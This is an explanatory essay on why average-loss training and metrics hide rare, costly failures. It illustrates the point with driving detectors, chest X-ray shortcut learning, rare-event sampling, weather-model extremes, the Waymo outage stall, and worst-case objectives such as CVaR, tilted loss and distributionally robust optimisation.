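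Some losses end the activity that was supposed to make up for them. Suppose a regulator will withdraw a fleet's licence after its second miss in a year. The second miss then does more damage than the first, so no fixed cost per miss is right. The operator can still minimise an expected cost by assigning costs to whole years instead of scenes, and the theorem supports doing so. But the cost of a year is no longer the sum of the costs of its scenes, so the operator can't minimise it by giving each training example its own weight, as the cost-sensitive methods do.

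### One fault in every copy

Averaging is normally easier to justify at large scale. The owner of a single car with detector D runs a very small risk of hitting someone, but a regulator considering a billion scenes can predict the totals fairly closely. If errors are independent, D will miss about 1,000 pedestrians, give or take 60, and C will brake needlessly about 10 million times. The regulator's attitude to risk therefore matters little, and the only decision left is which total is worse.

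In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks on whose behalf a machine such as a self-driving car makes decisions. If it acts for its individual user, it should reflect people's judgements about single choices, which are often risk-averse. Thoma does not think such risk aversion is always irrational or immoral. If the machine acts for the designers or regulators who control many machines at once, each choice is one of a great many similar ones. Thoma argues that the machine should then be risk-neutral, because this almost certainly gives better results in total.

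The "almost certainly" depends on errors being close to independent, but copies of one model share all their weak spots. Suppose D misses pedestrians only in a kind of freezing fog that comes in one year out of 100, and that in such a year the fleet misses 100,000 of them in its billion scenes. The expected number is still 1,000 a year and the mean cost is still 0.01 per scene. But in 99 years out of 100 nobody gets hurt, and a test in one of those years would find no fault. A larger fleet doesn't smooth this out, because doubling the number of cars doubles the number of pedestrians missed in a foggy year.

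Whether the foggy version of D is worse than the steady one depends on how harm grows with the number of misses. If 100,000 misses in one winter do more than 100 times the damage of 1,000, because hospitals fill up or people lose trust in automated cars altogether, the operator needs a cost function for the fleet's total misses. If harm is proportional to the number of misses, the expected costs are equal, and anyone who still prefers the steady version objects to averaging itself. Thoma also assumes that the machine can assign precise probabilities to outcomes, but a developer may have no good estimate of how often such fog occurs.

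### Caring more about the tail

One way to prefer C without changing the price is to judge detectors by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.1%, only the worst 1,000 of the million scenes count. Their average cost is 1 for C and 10 for D. (At an α of 1% or more, the two tie again.)

This preference can violate independence. Suppose a tyre defect causes crashes with a cost of 10,000 in 1,000 other scenes per million, whichever detector the car has. The worst 1,000 scenes now cost 10,000 each with either detector, so CVaR ranks C and D as equals. The missed pedestrian no longer affects the ranking, even though the tyre defect is the same with both detectors.

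Ordinary people violate independence too. The best-known case is a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, in which a draw picks one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, but lottery 3 to lottery 4. The last column is the same within each pair, and removing it makes the two pairs identical, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1 to prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3. A rule that takes account of both the average and the tail reproduces the popular choices. If a lottery's score is its average prize plus the average prize of its ten worst tickets, lottery 2 beats lottery 1 by 4,800 to 4,569, and lottery 3 beats lottery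 4 by 825 to 816.

Many philosophers and economists find independence compelling in the abstract and still don't think these choices are irrational. Tail-focused preferences also have a definite structure. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (Andrieu, De Lara and Seck, 2009) considers someone who maximises expected return while keeping CVaR below a limit. Such a person behaves like a pessimist who has a family of utility functions and judges each option by the least favourable of them. This behaviour lies outside standard expected utility theory. Violating independence is a real drawback of tail-focused preferences, but it hardly refutes them.

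Most of the dispute over C and D is therefore about the cost function. Changing it can address doubts about how bad a miss is. It can also account for losses that end an operation and harm that grows faster than the number of errors, provided that the developer assigns costs to the combined outcome of many scenes and not just to each scene separately. The dispute is about averaging itself only for people who agree on all the costs and probabilities and still want to avoid the rare disaster, or who object to putting the whole burden on one pedestrian when thousands of passengers could share it.

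### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Most published results in medical AI are averages over patients that count every error equally, however severe, and the data often don't record which cases are dangerous.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a single label, such as "lung cancer", covers several visually and clinically distinct subsets that nobody has labelled. A model can do badly on a small subset while good results on the larger ones keep its overall score high.

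Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The team used an existing neural network built for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, then labelled the test images for drains so that the team could score cases with and without drains separately.

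| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The network was much worse at finding the patients who still needed treatment. Drains are easy to see and were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so a model can lower its average training loss by learning to detect them. The loss does not reflect that a drain is inserted after someone has already diagnosed the patient.

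If both groups are compared with the same images, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the number of cases in each. If 80% of cases have drains, that average would be 0.91, a little above the reported 0.87. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses later labels and reports a lower share, with drains in 63% of the pneumothorax images in the collection's official test set. That would give an overall AUC of 0.88. With either share, treated patients carry most of the weight in the overall AUC.

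The other results in the 2019 study were milder. A hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 missed 1.9% of fractures overall, but 10% of the subtle ones and 8.9% of those in the "cervical" category, named after the neck of the thigh bone. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a model that classified images as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A weak subgroup is a safety problem only if its errors are harmful, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap for degenerative joint disease matters to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

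### What later tests found

Much larger models can have the same weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight models that others had trained on large collections of general or medical images. They kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. They then examined the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces by volume. One medical model, MedImageInsight, had an overall AUC of 0.958, but it found only 50.0% of the small pneumothoraces without a chest tube, compared with 96.7% of those with one. Each of the eight models found between 44% and 58% of the small pneumothoraces without a tube.

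There were 457 small cases with a tube and 138 without. At MedImageInsight's rates, a classifier would find about 86% of all these cases. It would miss about 15 patients with a tube and 69 without, so the untreated patients, about a quarter of the total, would account for some 80% of the misses. If missed untreated cases were weighted more heavily, they would account for nearly all of the loss.

When Li and colleagues retrained the whole model on this task, its detection rate without a tube rose to 72.0%, while the overall AUC barely changed (0.959). A developer who looked only at the overall AUC would have seen no reason to retrain. The untreated group is small, and the 95% confidence interval around the original 50.0% runs from 28.6% to 64.0%. Li and colleagues compare that rate to random guessing, but the comparison isn't justified without the false alarm rate for the same group. Their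 shortcut explanation is also supported by the models' poor outlining of the trapped air, even when the image showed a tube and they had classified the patient correctly.

The size of the gap varies a good deal. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on pairs of images and text, and five did better on images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues later trained a classifier on the internal features of one of the five, MedCLIP, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain status. A drain can't give the answer away when every image in the comparison has one, which may partly explain the smaller difference. Their drain labels for these images came from another neural network and were unreliable. Of five images they inspected by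 eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one.

An average can also hide good performance on the severe cases. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial Fujifilm product on X-rays of emergency and intensive care patients who were lying down, and checked its results against CT scans. The software found 61.0% of pneumothoraces overall, but 97.4% of the large ones, which are the most likely to need a drain, and 44.9% of the small ones. Drains were about equally common in the cases it found (45%) and missed (42%), so there was no sign that it relied on drains as a shortcut.

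Accuracy is an even less informative average when the disease is rare. A Dublin hospital uses a commercial tool from Aidoc to look for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, report an accuracy of 99.6% on 4,344 scans. The tool found 21 of the 32 clots. A program that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 99.3%.

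The tool may still have helped patients. The hospital reported such a clot on 0.35% of scans before it introduced the tool and 0.63% afterwards, perhaps partly because radiologists looked more carefully. The tool caught all seven recent clots in the large central arteries, and most of the clots it missed were in smaller arteries, where doctors are unsure how much treatment helps. However, the study treated the radiologists' reports as the truth, so a clot that both the tool and the radiologists missed would count as a correct result.

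### Finding the hidden groups

Reporting results by subgroup can reveal errors that an average hides, but only if someone knows which subgroups to check. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits usually divide patients by recorded categories, so they can't detect failures that depend on image properties missing from the clinical records. Training methods that aim to raise worst-group accuracy have the same problem because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), they typically assume that developers already have the information needed to define the groups.

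Software can help with the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a standard clustering algorithm to the network's internal features for the pneumothorax cases and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. This difference would have alerted a radiologist to the problem. The same method failed on the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, because the subsets that mattered were about equally common in the clusters.

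Even when the groups are known, they may contain too few cases to draw firm conclusions. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared screening with and without AI for 45,602 women and found no notable differences across 29 subgroups, but 25 of these had fewer than 300 cancers. Women screened on Siemens machines had only 35 cancers, and the share detected was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference.

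## Rare events that the training data lack

Estimates for groups with few cases are uncertain, but a data set may contain no examples at all of the rarest dangers. The model then learns nothing about them, and the average loss does not show that they are missing.

### One in a million

Detector D misses one pedestrian per million driving scenes, at a cost of 10,000, so its true mean cost is 0.01 per scene. A developer who tests it on 1,000,000 independent scenes has about a 37% chance of seeing no misses ((1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000).

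| Misses in the test | Chance | Estimated mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.01 (correct) |
| 2 | 18% | 0.02 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.03 or more |

D's estimated cost is at least double its true cost in 26% of tests. Detector C has the same mean cost, but from 10,000 needless brakes, so its estimate would nearly always fall between 0.0098 and 0.0102. Even if a miss cost 20,000, making D twice as bad as C, D would still look perfect in 37% of tests. The typical relative error in D's estimate is one divided by the square root of the expected number of misses. To reduce it to 10%, the developer needs about 100 misses, or 100 million scenes.

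A large training set can still lack many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, each with a probability of one in a million per scene. A training set of a million scenes will contain about 1,000 such events, but about 368 of the kinds will not appear in it. A self-driving car using the trained model will meet one of those missing kinds about once in every 2,700 scenes. Ten million scenes would probably include every kind, but would still miss about 37% of any kinds that were ten times rarer. These figures assume that scenes are independent. A million video frames from a few hundred drives contain far fewer separate situations, so the chance of missing a given kind of event is higher.

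### Heavy tails

So far every miss has had the same cost. If costs vary widely, the average can be even harder to estimate. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. Abrecht and colleagues consider such tails a particular challenge for driving data because one cannot ignore the events in them.

As an extreme example, suppose the probability that an accident costs more than x is x^(−1.1), for x of at least 1. The costliest one in a million accidents then account for about 28% of the expected cost. In most samples of a million accidents, these rare accidents contribute too little to the total, so the average is too low. Occasionally a sample includes an extremely costly accident, and its average is far too high. Halving the error of the average takes about 2,000 times as many examples, compared with four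 times as many for data with finite variance.

The average can also mislead when costs have a finite variance. An accident with a probability of one in a billion per scene will appear in only about one in 1,000 data sets of a million scenes. In that data set, the average will overstate the accident's expected cost per scene a thousandfold, an error of about 32 standard errors. If the average followed a bell curve, one in 1,000 data sets would have an error larger than about 3.3 standard errors. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) calls the sample mean far from optimal for heavy-tailed distributions.

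Statisticians have better estimators, such as the median-of-means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and reports the median of those averages. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that its error bounds resemble those for bell-shaped data whenever the variance is finite. For 99.9% confidence, the paper's method uses 61 groups. But if a developer applies it to detector D's million scenes, one or two misses can affect only one or two groups, so the median is zero. The bound still holds because the standard error is 0.01, as large as the average cost being estimated. A better estimator limits how much an extreme value distorts the estimate, but it can't supply information about events that the sample lacks.

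### What a model does without data

Suppose a model learns braking distances from tests at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h, and the true distance grows with the square of the speed, from 0.5 metres at 10 km/h to 12.5 metres at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, a rule that copies the nearest example predicts 12.5 metres. A rule that extends the line through the last two points predicts 35 metres, and a quadratic curve predicts the correct 50. All three rules fit the tests exactly, so we cannot use average loss to choose between them.

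When several functions fit the training data equally well, the choice between them depends on the model's built-in preference for some functions over others, which Varshney and Alemzadeh call inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the architecture and training procedure and is hard to inspect. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks with equal losses can have completely different hidden failures.

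In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, averaged over a box 100 km across. Three AI weather models with different designs had been trained on the same historical record, in which the highest such value for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing and location right but put the peak below 33 mm.

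A model could succeed by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They found evidence only for translocation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the strong storms would have been a cleaner test, but it required too much computation, so they relied on fine-tuning and on tracing which regions influenced the forecast.

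Some of the same researchers had already run the cleaner test on another model, FourCastNet. When they removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from its training data, it could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed these cyclones from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast category 5 cyclones in that basin. This may help explain why Wessel and colleagues found such good forecasts of record heat. They defined a record separately for each location, month and time of day, so heat that set a record in one place may have resembled heat elsewhere in the training data. Forecasts are likely to be worse for an event stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

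### When the rare becomes common

The true frequency of an event can also change after training, or a new kind of event can appear. This is called distribution shift, and it needs a different remedy from rarity. More data from the same source will eventually include a rare event, but more data from before a shift will still describe the old conditions.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride across the city. The cars' rule was to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, the fleet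 crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. It reported no notable problems in the first hours, but requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials said more than 60 cars were moved by hand, and showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

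The harm came from many cars waiting for confirmation at dark signals at the same time. A test set with an occasional dark signal would have shown little more than single cars waiting, which does little harm. Waymo has since added alerts for surges in confirmation requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they need to ask less often. Better training data alone would not have fixed the problem, which was at least partly due to staffing and procedure.

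Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a failure came from a rare event or a shift in the distribution. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because the software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) says that the recall followed severe weather in San Antonio, and that the company had data from 170 million driverless miles. Floods may have been too rare in those miles, or more common in San Antonio than in the company's older markets. The defect may also have had nothing to do with training data.

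If the developer knows the new frequencies, a standard correction is to multiply each example's loss by its new frequency divided by its old one. An event that goes from one in a million to one in 1,000 gets a weight of 1,000. This correction doesn't work if the training set has no example of the event, because there is no loss to multiply.

### Training on the worst example

Suppose 100 of a million training scenes show a child running out between parked cars. A model that gets all 100 wrong and everything else right has a training error of 0.01%. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, propose minimising the largest loss on any training example instead of the average. A model that fits every example perfectly minimises both, but training usually ends before the model reaches a perfect fit. The model can then have a tiny average loss and still fail on every rare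 example, whereas a maximum zero-one loss below 1 requires every prediction to be right.

A common argument against such precision is that a training set measures the true error only roughly, so pushing the training error far below the sampling noise is wasted effort. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler reply that this relies on worst-case bounds and on a goal of low overall error. They consider a developer who wants an error of at most ε both on typical cases and on rare ones, when rare cases make up only a small share λ of the data. If the rare cases had to teach the model everything, the training set would need roughly d/(λε) examples, where d is the VC dimension of the candidates. Their theorem gives a smaller number, which without constants and logarithms is

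d/ε + d₁/(cλ)

Here d₁ is the VC dimension of only those candidates that do well on typical cases. The number c marks the upper end of a gap in these candidates' errors on the rare cases, which are all either at most ε or more than c. With d = 1,000, d₁ = 10, ε = 1%, λ = 0.01% and c = 1/8, the requirement falls from a billion examples to about 900,000, of which 90 are rare.

Face detection is an example. From typical images, a model can learn what eyes, noses, mouths and skin colour look like, but it may not learn which of these a face must have. A watermelon can have the right shape and something like eyes. Suppose that the right rule requires all four features, that each rare image lacks one of them, and that each feature is the missing one in at least an eighth of rare images. Any wrong rule then fails on at least an eighth of rare images, and 33 of them are enough to rule out every wrong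 rule with 95% probability. If some wrong rules failed on only 1% of rare images, ruling them out could take over 400. A few rare examples are therefore enough only when the model has already learned most of what it needs from typical cases and the remaining wrong rules fail often on rare ones. The model must also fit the rare examples it has.

To find such a model, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler set up a game in which a sampler picks examples with high losses and the model learns from whatever it picks:

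- Every training example starts with the same weight.
- At each step, the sampler tosses a coin. On heads it draws any example at random, and on tails it draws in proportion to the weights.
- The model makes an ordinary training update on that example.
- The sampler multiplies the example's weight by exp(η · loss / p), where p was the chance of drawing it and η sets the step size.

With the recommended η of 1/(2m) for m examples, the first mistake on an example raises its weight by about 65%, and a correct answer leaves it unchanged. Examples that the model keeps getting wrong are therefore drawn more and more often, while the random half of the draws still includes the others. In theory the final predictor is a vote or average over several saved versions of the model, but in the experiments the last version did nearly as well.

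They tested their method on about 274,000 small image crops, of which 28,000 showed faces. It reached zero training error after about 30 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, the model misclassifies one example in 769, or about one in every 12 batches of 64, so most of the computation goes into examples it has already learned. The test error was 0.14% (roughly 38 mistakes) with their method and 0.35% (roughly 96) with ordinary training. AdaBoost, an older method that also concentrates on mistakes, needed fewer passes to reach zero training error, but its final predictor combined ten networks, so it took ten times as long to run.

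Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler ran the test under favourable conditions. Before the comparison, they trained a network of the same design and discarded every image it misclassified, to ensure that a perfect fit existed. This probably removed mislabelled images and some of the hardest correctly labelled ones. They also did not score rare images separately, so the lower test error is consistent with their argument about rare cases but does not confirm it.

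### One wrong label

A single labelling error can make the maximum loss a poor training objective. Suppose the training set contains the same scene twice, once labelled "pedestrian" and once "clear". The larger of the two losses is smallest when the model gives each label a probability of 50%, which makes the log loss 0.69 on each copy. Every model that does this and keeps its other losses below 0.69 has the same maximum loss, so training could stop when the model gives the correct labels of the other scenes probabilities only slightly above 50%.

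Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest two known remedies. One is to train on a small random subsample, which will probably leave out the few bad examples but keep many of the rare ones. Their worked case requires about 4,600 rare examples for each bad one. If one label in a million scenes were wrong, the subsample would have 10,000 scenes. Real data sets usually have many more errors than that, and an event with thousands of examples is hardly rare.

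The other remedy is to let the training procedure ignore up to K examples. It will tend to ignore those with the highest losses, which may be the rare cases the method was meant to protect. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler assume that bad examples are fewer than rare ones, but a developer can't distinguish them by loss alone. People can check the labels of the few hundred examples with the highest losses, and Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend human help with labelling difficult or rare cases. Averaging over the worst fraction of cases, as CVaR does, is less sensitive to one wrong label but needs enough data in the tail.

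### Collecting and simulating rare cases

None of these methods helps with an event that has no examples, so developers also collect or simulate examples. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global weather model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary weather data. The model forecast cyclone intensity better than specialised regional models did. Meteorologists have decades of data on real cyclones, but nobody can stage thousands of real crashes, so research on driving relies heavily on simulation.

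In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) added 47,553 simulated samples to 28,130 real ones. Only 12% of the real samples were from night driving, compared with 41% of the simulated ones. The simulated samples also included 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as pedestrians stepping into the road. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path on real test data.

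| Training data | Night | Turns | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Real plus simulation in the natural mix | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Real plus simulation focused on hard cases | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Simulated data helped in general, and focusing on hard cases helped further. But the benefit depended on the model. VAD, an older driving model, improved by about 1% or not at all in these conditions. RoboTron-Sim's inputs include the camera geometry and a label marking each scene as real or simulated, which seem to help it transfer what it learns. The result is limited because the test was open-loop, so a bad decision never changed what happened next, and because night, turns and rain are much more common than the 13 dangerous events.

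In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to add the other cameras' views to real front-camera videos of unusual events. They then tested NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo R1 on long-tail events, such as work zones and unusual vehicles, in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions change the scene. Its collision rate fell from 58.8% to zero after fine-tuning with the synthesised data. But a control version, fine-tuned only on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories, already reached 11.1%, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require the rare cases.

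The remaining gain is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report 53 test events, but their overall collision rates are consistent with totals of only 17 or 18, in which case the drop from 11.1% to zero would represent two events. Adding videos from a Waymo data set improved the driving scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but raised the collision rate at complex intersections from zero to 12.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute this increase to the Waymo videos having too few intersections with cones or people directing traffic.

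Other teams generate collision scenarios. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, altered recorded drives to produce five types of collision, and planners fine-tuned on these became more robust. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) starts from the moment of impact and works backwards to how the vehicles could have got there. Agents trained on these scenarios also drove more safely.

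A simulated danger is useful only if it resembles a real one and exposes a weakness in the model. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators can produce scenes that look dangerous but are physically implausible, so better performance in them may not reduce danger on real roads. *SPHINX* (2026) argues that variety is also not enough, and that scenarios should target the reasons a particular driving policy fails.

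Adding rare cases to the training data also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose pedestrians appear in 10% of the training scenes but only one in 10,000 real ones. When the model gives a probability of 5%, the true probability is about 0.005%, provided that the added scenes look like real ones. With the earlier braking threshold of 0.01%, the car should drive on, but it would brake if it used the uncorrected 5%.

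## Training objectives that give weight to the worst outcomes

ERM gives every training example equal weight, so a rare severe case can count for little even when the data contain it. Other objectives give more weight to the highest losses. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and most of the alternatives are closely related to it. These objectives can help a model avoid rare disasters, but only if severe errors have higher losses than mild ones. Training with them also uses far fewer examples than minimising the average loss does.

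### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk (VaR) is the point where the tail starts. It is the smallest value that at most a fraction α of the losses exceed:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ α

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With n examples, it is the average of the αn highest losses, if αn is a whole number.

Detectors C and D have the same mean cost. In a million scenes, C triggers needless braking 10,000 times, at a cost of 1 each time, and D misses one pedestrian, at a cost of 10,000.

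| α | Scenes in the tail | C's VaR | D's VaR | C's CVaR | D's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

At α = 0.1%, VaR ranks D ahead of C because it does not depend on how large the losses beyond the threshold are, whereas CVaR ranks C ahead. For CVaR, an α of 100% gives the mean loss, and an α of 1/n gives the largest loss on any example, the objective Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler proposed.

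Some papers instead label CVaR by the fraction of outcomes left out of the average. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) and *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) both write CVaR at 0.9 for the average over the worst 10%. With α as the worst fraction, that is CVaR at α = 10%.

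### Minimising CVaR

Gradient descent is easiest to apply to an average of separate losses, and CVaR is not one. Whether an example belongs to the tail depends on the losses of all the other examples, and these change as the model learns. In 2000, Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a form that removes most of the difficulty:

CVaR_α(L) = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / α }

Here (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. For a fixed η, the expectation is an ordinary average over examples. Raising η slightly increases the first term and reduces the second in proportion to the share of cases above η. These effects cancel when that share is α, so the best η is the VaR. For detector D at α = 0.1%, η = 0 gives 0.01/0.001 = 10, and η = 1 gives about 11. For C, η = 0 also gives 10, but η = 1 gives 1 because none of C's costs exceeds 1.

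One training step in Mandi and colleagues' method works as follows:

- The model makes predictions for a small batch of examples, and the program computes the loss on each.
- The program sets η to the loss that a fraction α of the batch exceeds.
- It gives each example a weight that depends on how its loss compares with η.
- It multiplies each example's gradient by the weight, adds up the results and adjusts the model.

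Suppose a batch has ten examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0, and α is 20%. Then η is 0.8. ERM averages all ten gradients to reduce the mean loss of 0.71. Exact CVaR training averages only the gradients of the last two, to reduce their mean loss of 2.25. Mandi and colleagues use a softer weight, 1/(1 + exp(−β(L/η − 1))), because otherwise a tiny change in one loss can abruptly change which examples count. With β = 5, the weight is about 1.00 for the loss of 3.0, 0.99 for 1.5, 0.50 for 0.8, 0.13 for 0.5 and 0.01 for 0.1.

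This works less well when α is very small. If α is 0.001, only about 12% of random batches of 128 examples contain any of the worst 0.1%. In the other batches, the program would give the most weight to an example outside the tail. The Rockafellar–Uryasev form can avoid this, because the developer can treat η as another parameter and adjust it gradually throughout training. But an example then affects the model only if its loss exceeds η, and its gradient is multiplied by 1/α, or 1,000. Most batches would leave the model unchanged and a few would change it a great deal, so training would be slow and erratic.

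### The tilted loss

A smoother way to emphasise high losses is the tilted loss, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, develop as a general replacement for the average:

(1/t) · log( average of exp(t·L) )

Its gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t·L). For the ten losses above, raising t moves the objective from the mean to the maximum.

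| t | Tilted loss | Weight of the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.71 (the mean) | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 5 | 2.54 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 2.88 | almost 100% |
| towards infinity | 3.00 (the maximum) | 100% |

Every example keeps some weight, and the objective is smooth whenever the loss is. For a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove that raising t above zero never increases the trained model's largest training loss and never reduces its average training loss, so the developer is trading one for the other.

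The right t depends on the scale of the losses. With t = 0.0001, the tilted cost is 0.010 for detector C and 0.017 for D. Raising t to 0.001 leaves C's cost at 0.010 but increases D's to about 22. CVaR is easier to interpret, because α is a share of cases and does not depend on the units of cost. The tilted loss is also unusable when costs are heavy-tailed. For example, if the probability of a cost above x falls as x^(−1.1), the expected value of exp(t·L) is infinite for every positive t.

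### The worst distribution in a set

Both objectives are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) describes DRO as a generalisation of ERM that minimises the worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions:

min over h of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[L] ]

U is a set of distributions the developer wants to guard against, typically those within some distance of the training data. ERM is the case where U contains only the training distribution. In Group DRO, U contains the possible mixtures of known groups.

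The result is CVaR when U contains every reweighting of the data in which no example's weight exceeds 1/α times its original value. Each of n examples starts with a weight of 1/n, so the cap is 1/(αn). The weights must sum to 1, so the expected loss is highest when the αn examples with the highest losses each get 1/(αn) and the rest get nothing. The expected loss is then the average loss over those αn examples, which is CVaR.

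For detector D at α = 0.1%, the worst reweighting makes the scene with the missed pedestrian 1,000 times as common, so it comes up once in 1,000 scenes and the mean cost per scene is 10. For C, the worst reweighting makes every scene a needless brake, and the mean cost is 1. A developer who thinks a dangerous kind of scene could become up to 100 times as common in use can set α to 1%. The result is rather pessimistic, because it assumes that the weights shift in whichever way raises the model's mean cost most.

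The tilted loss corresponds to a different restriction on Q. It equals the maximum over Q of E_Q[L] minus a penalty of 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far Q departs from the data. A larger t reduces the penalty for a given departure. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) discusses the connections between tilting, VaR, CVaR and DRO.

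These reweightings cannot add an event that is missing from the data, and neither can the correction for known new frequencies. Some versions of DRO also let Q put probability on inputs near the training examples, but that helps only if the missing event resembles something in the data.

### When every error counts the same

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that CVaR has no advantage over ERM when the loss depends only on whether a prediction is right or wrong and the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input.

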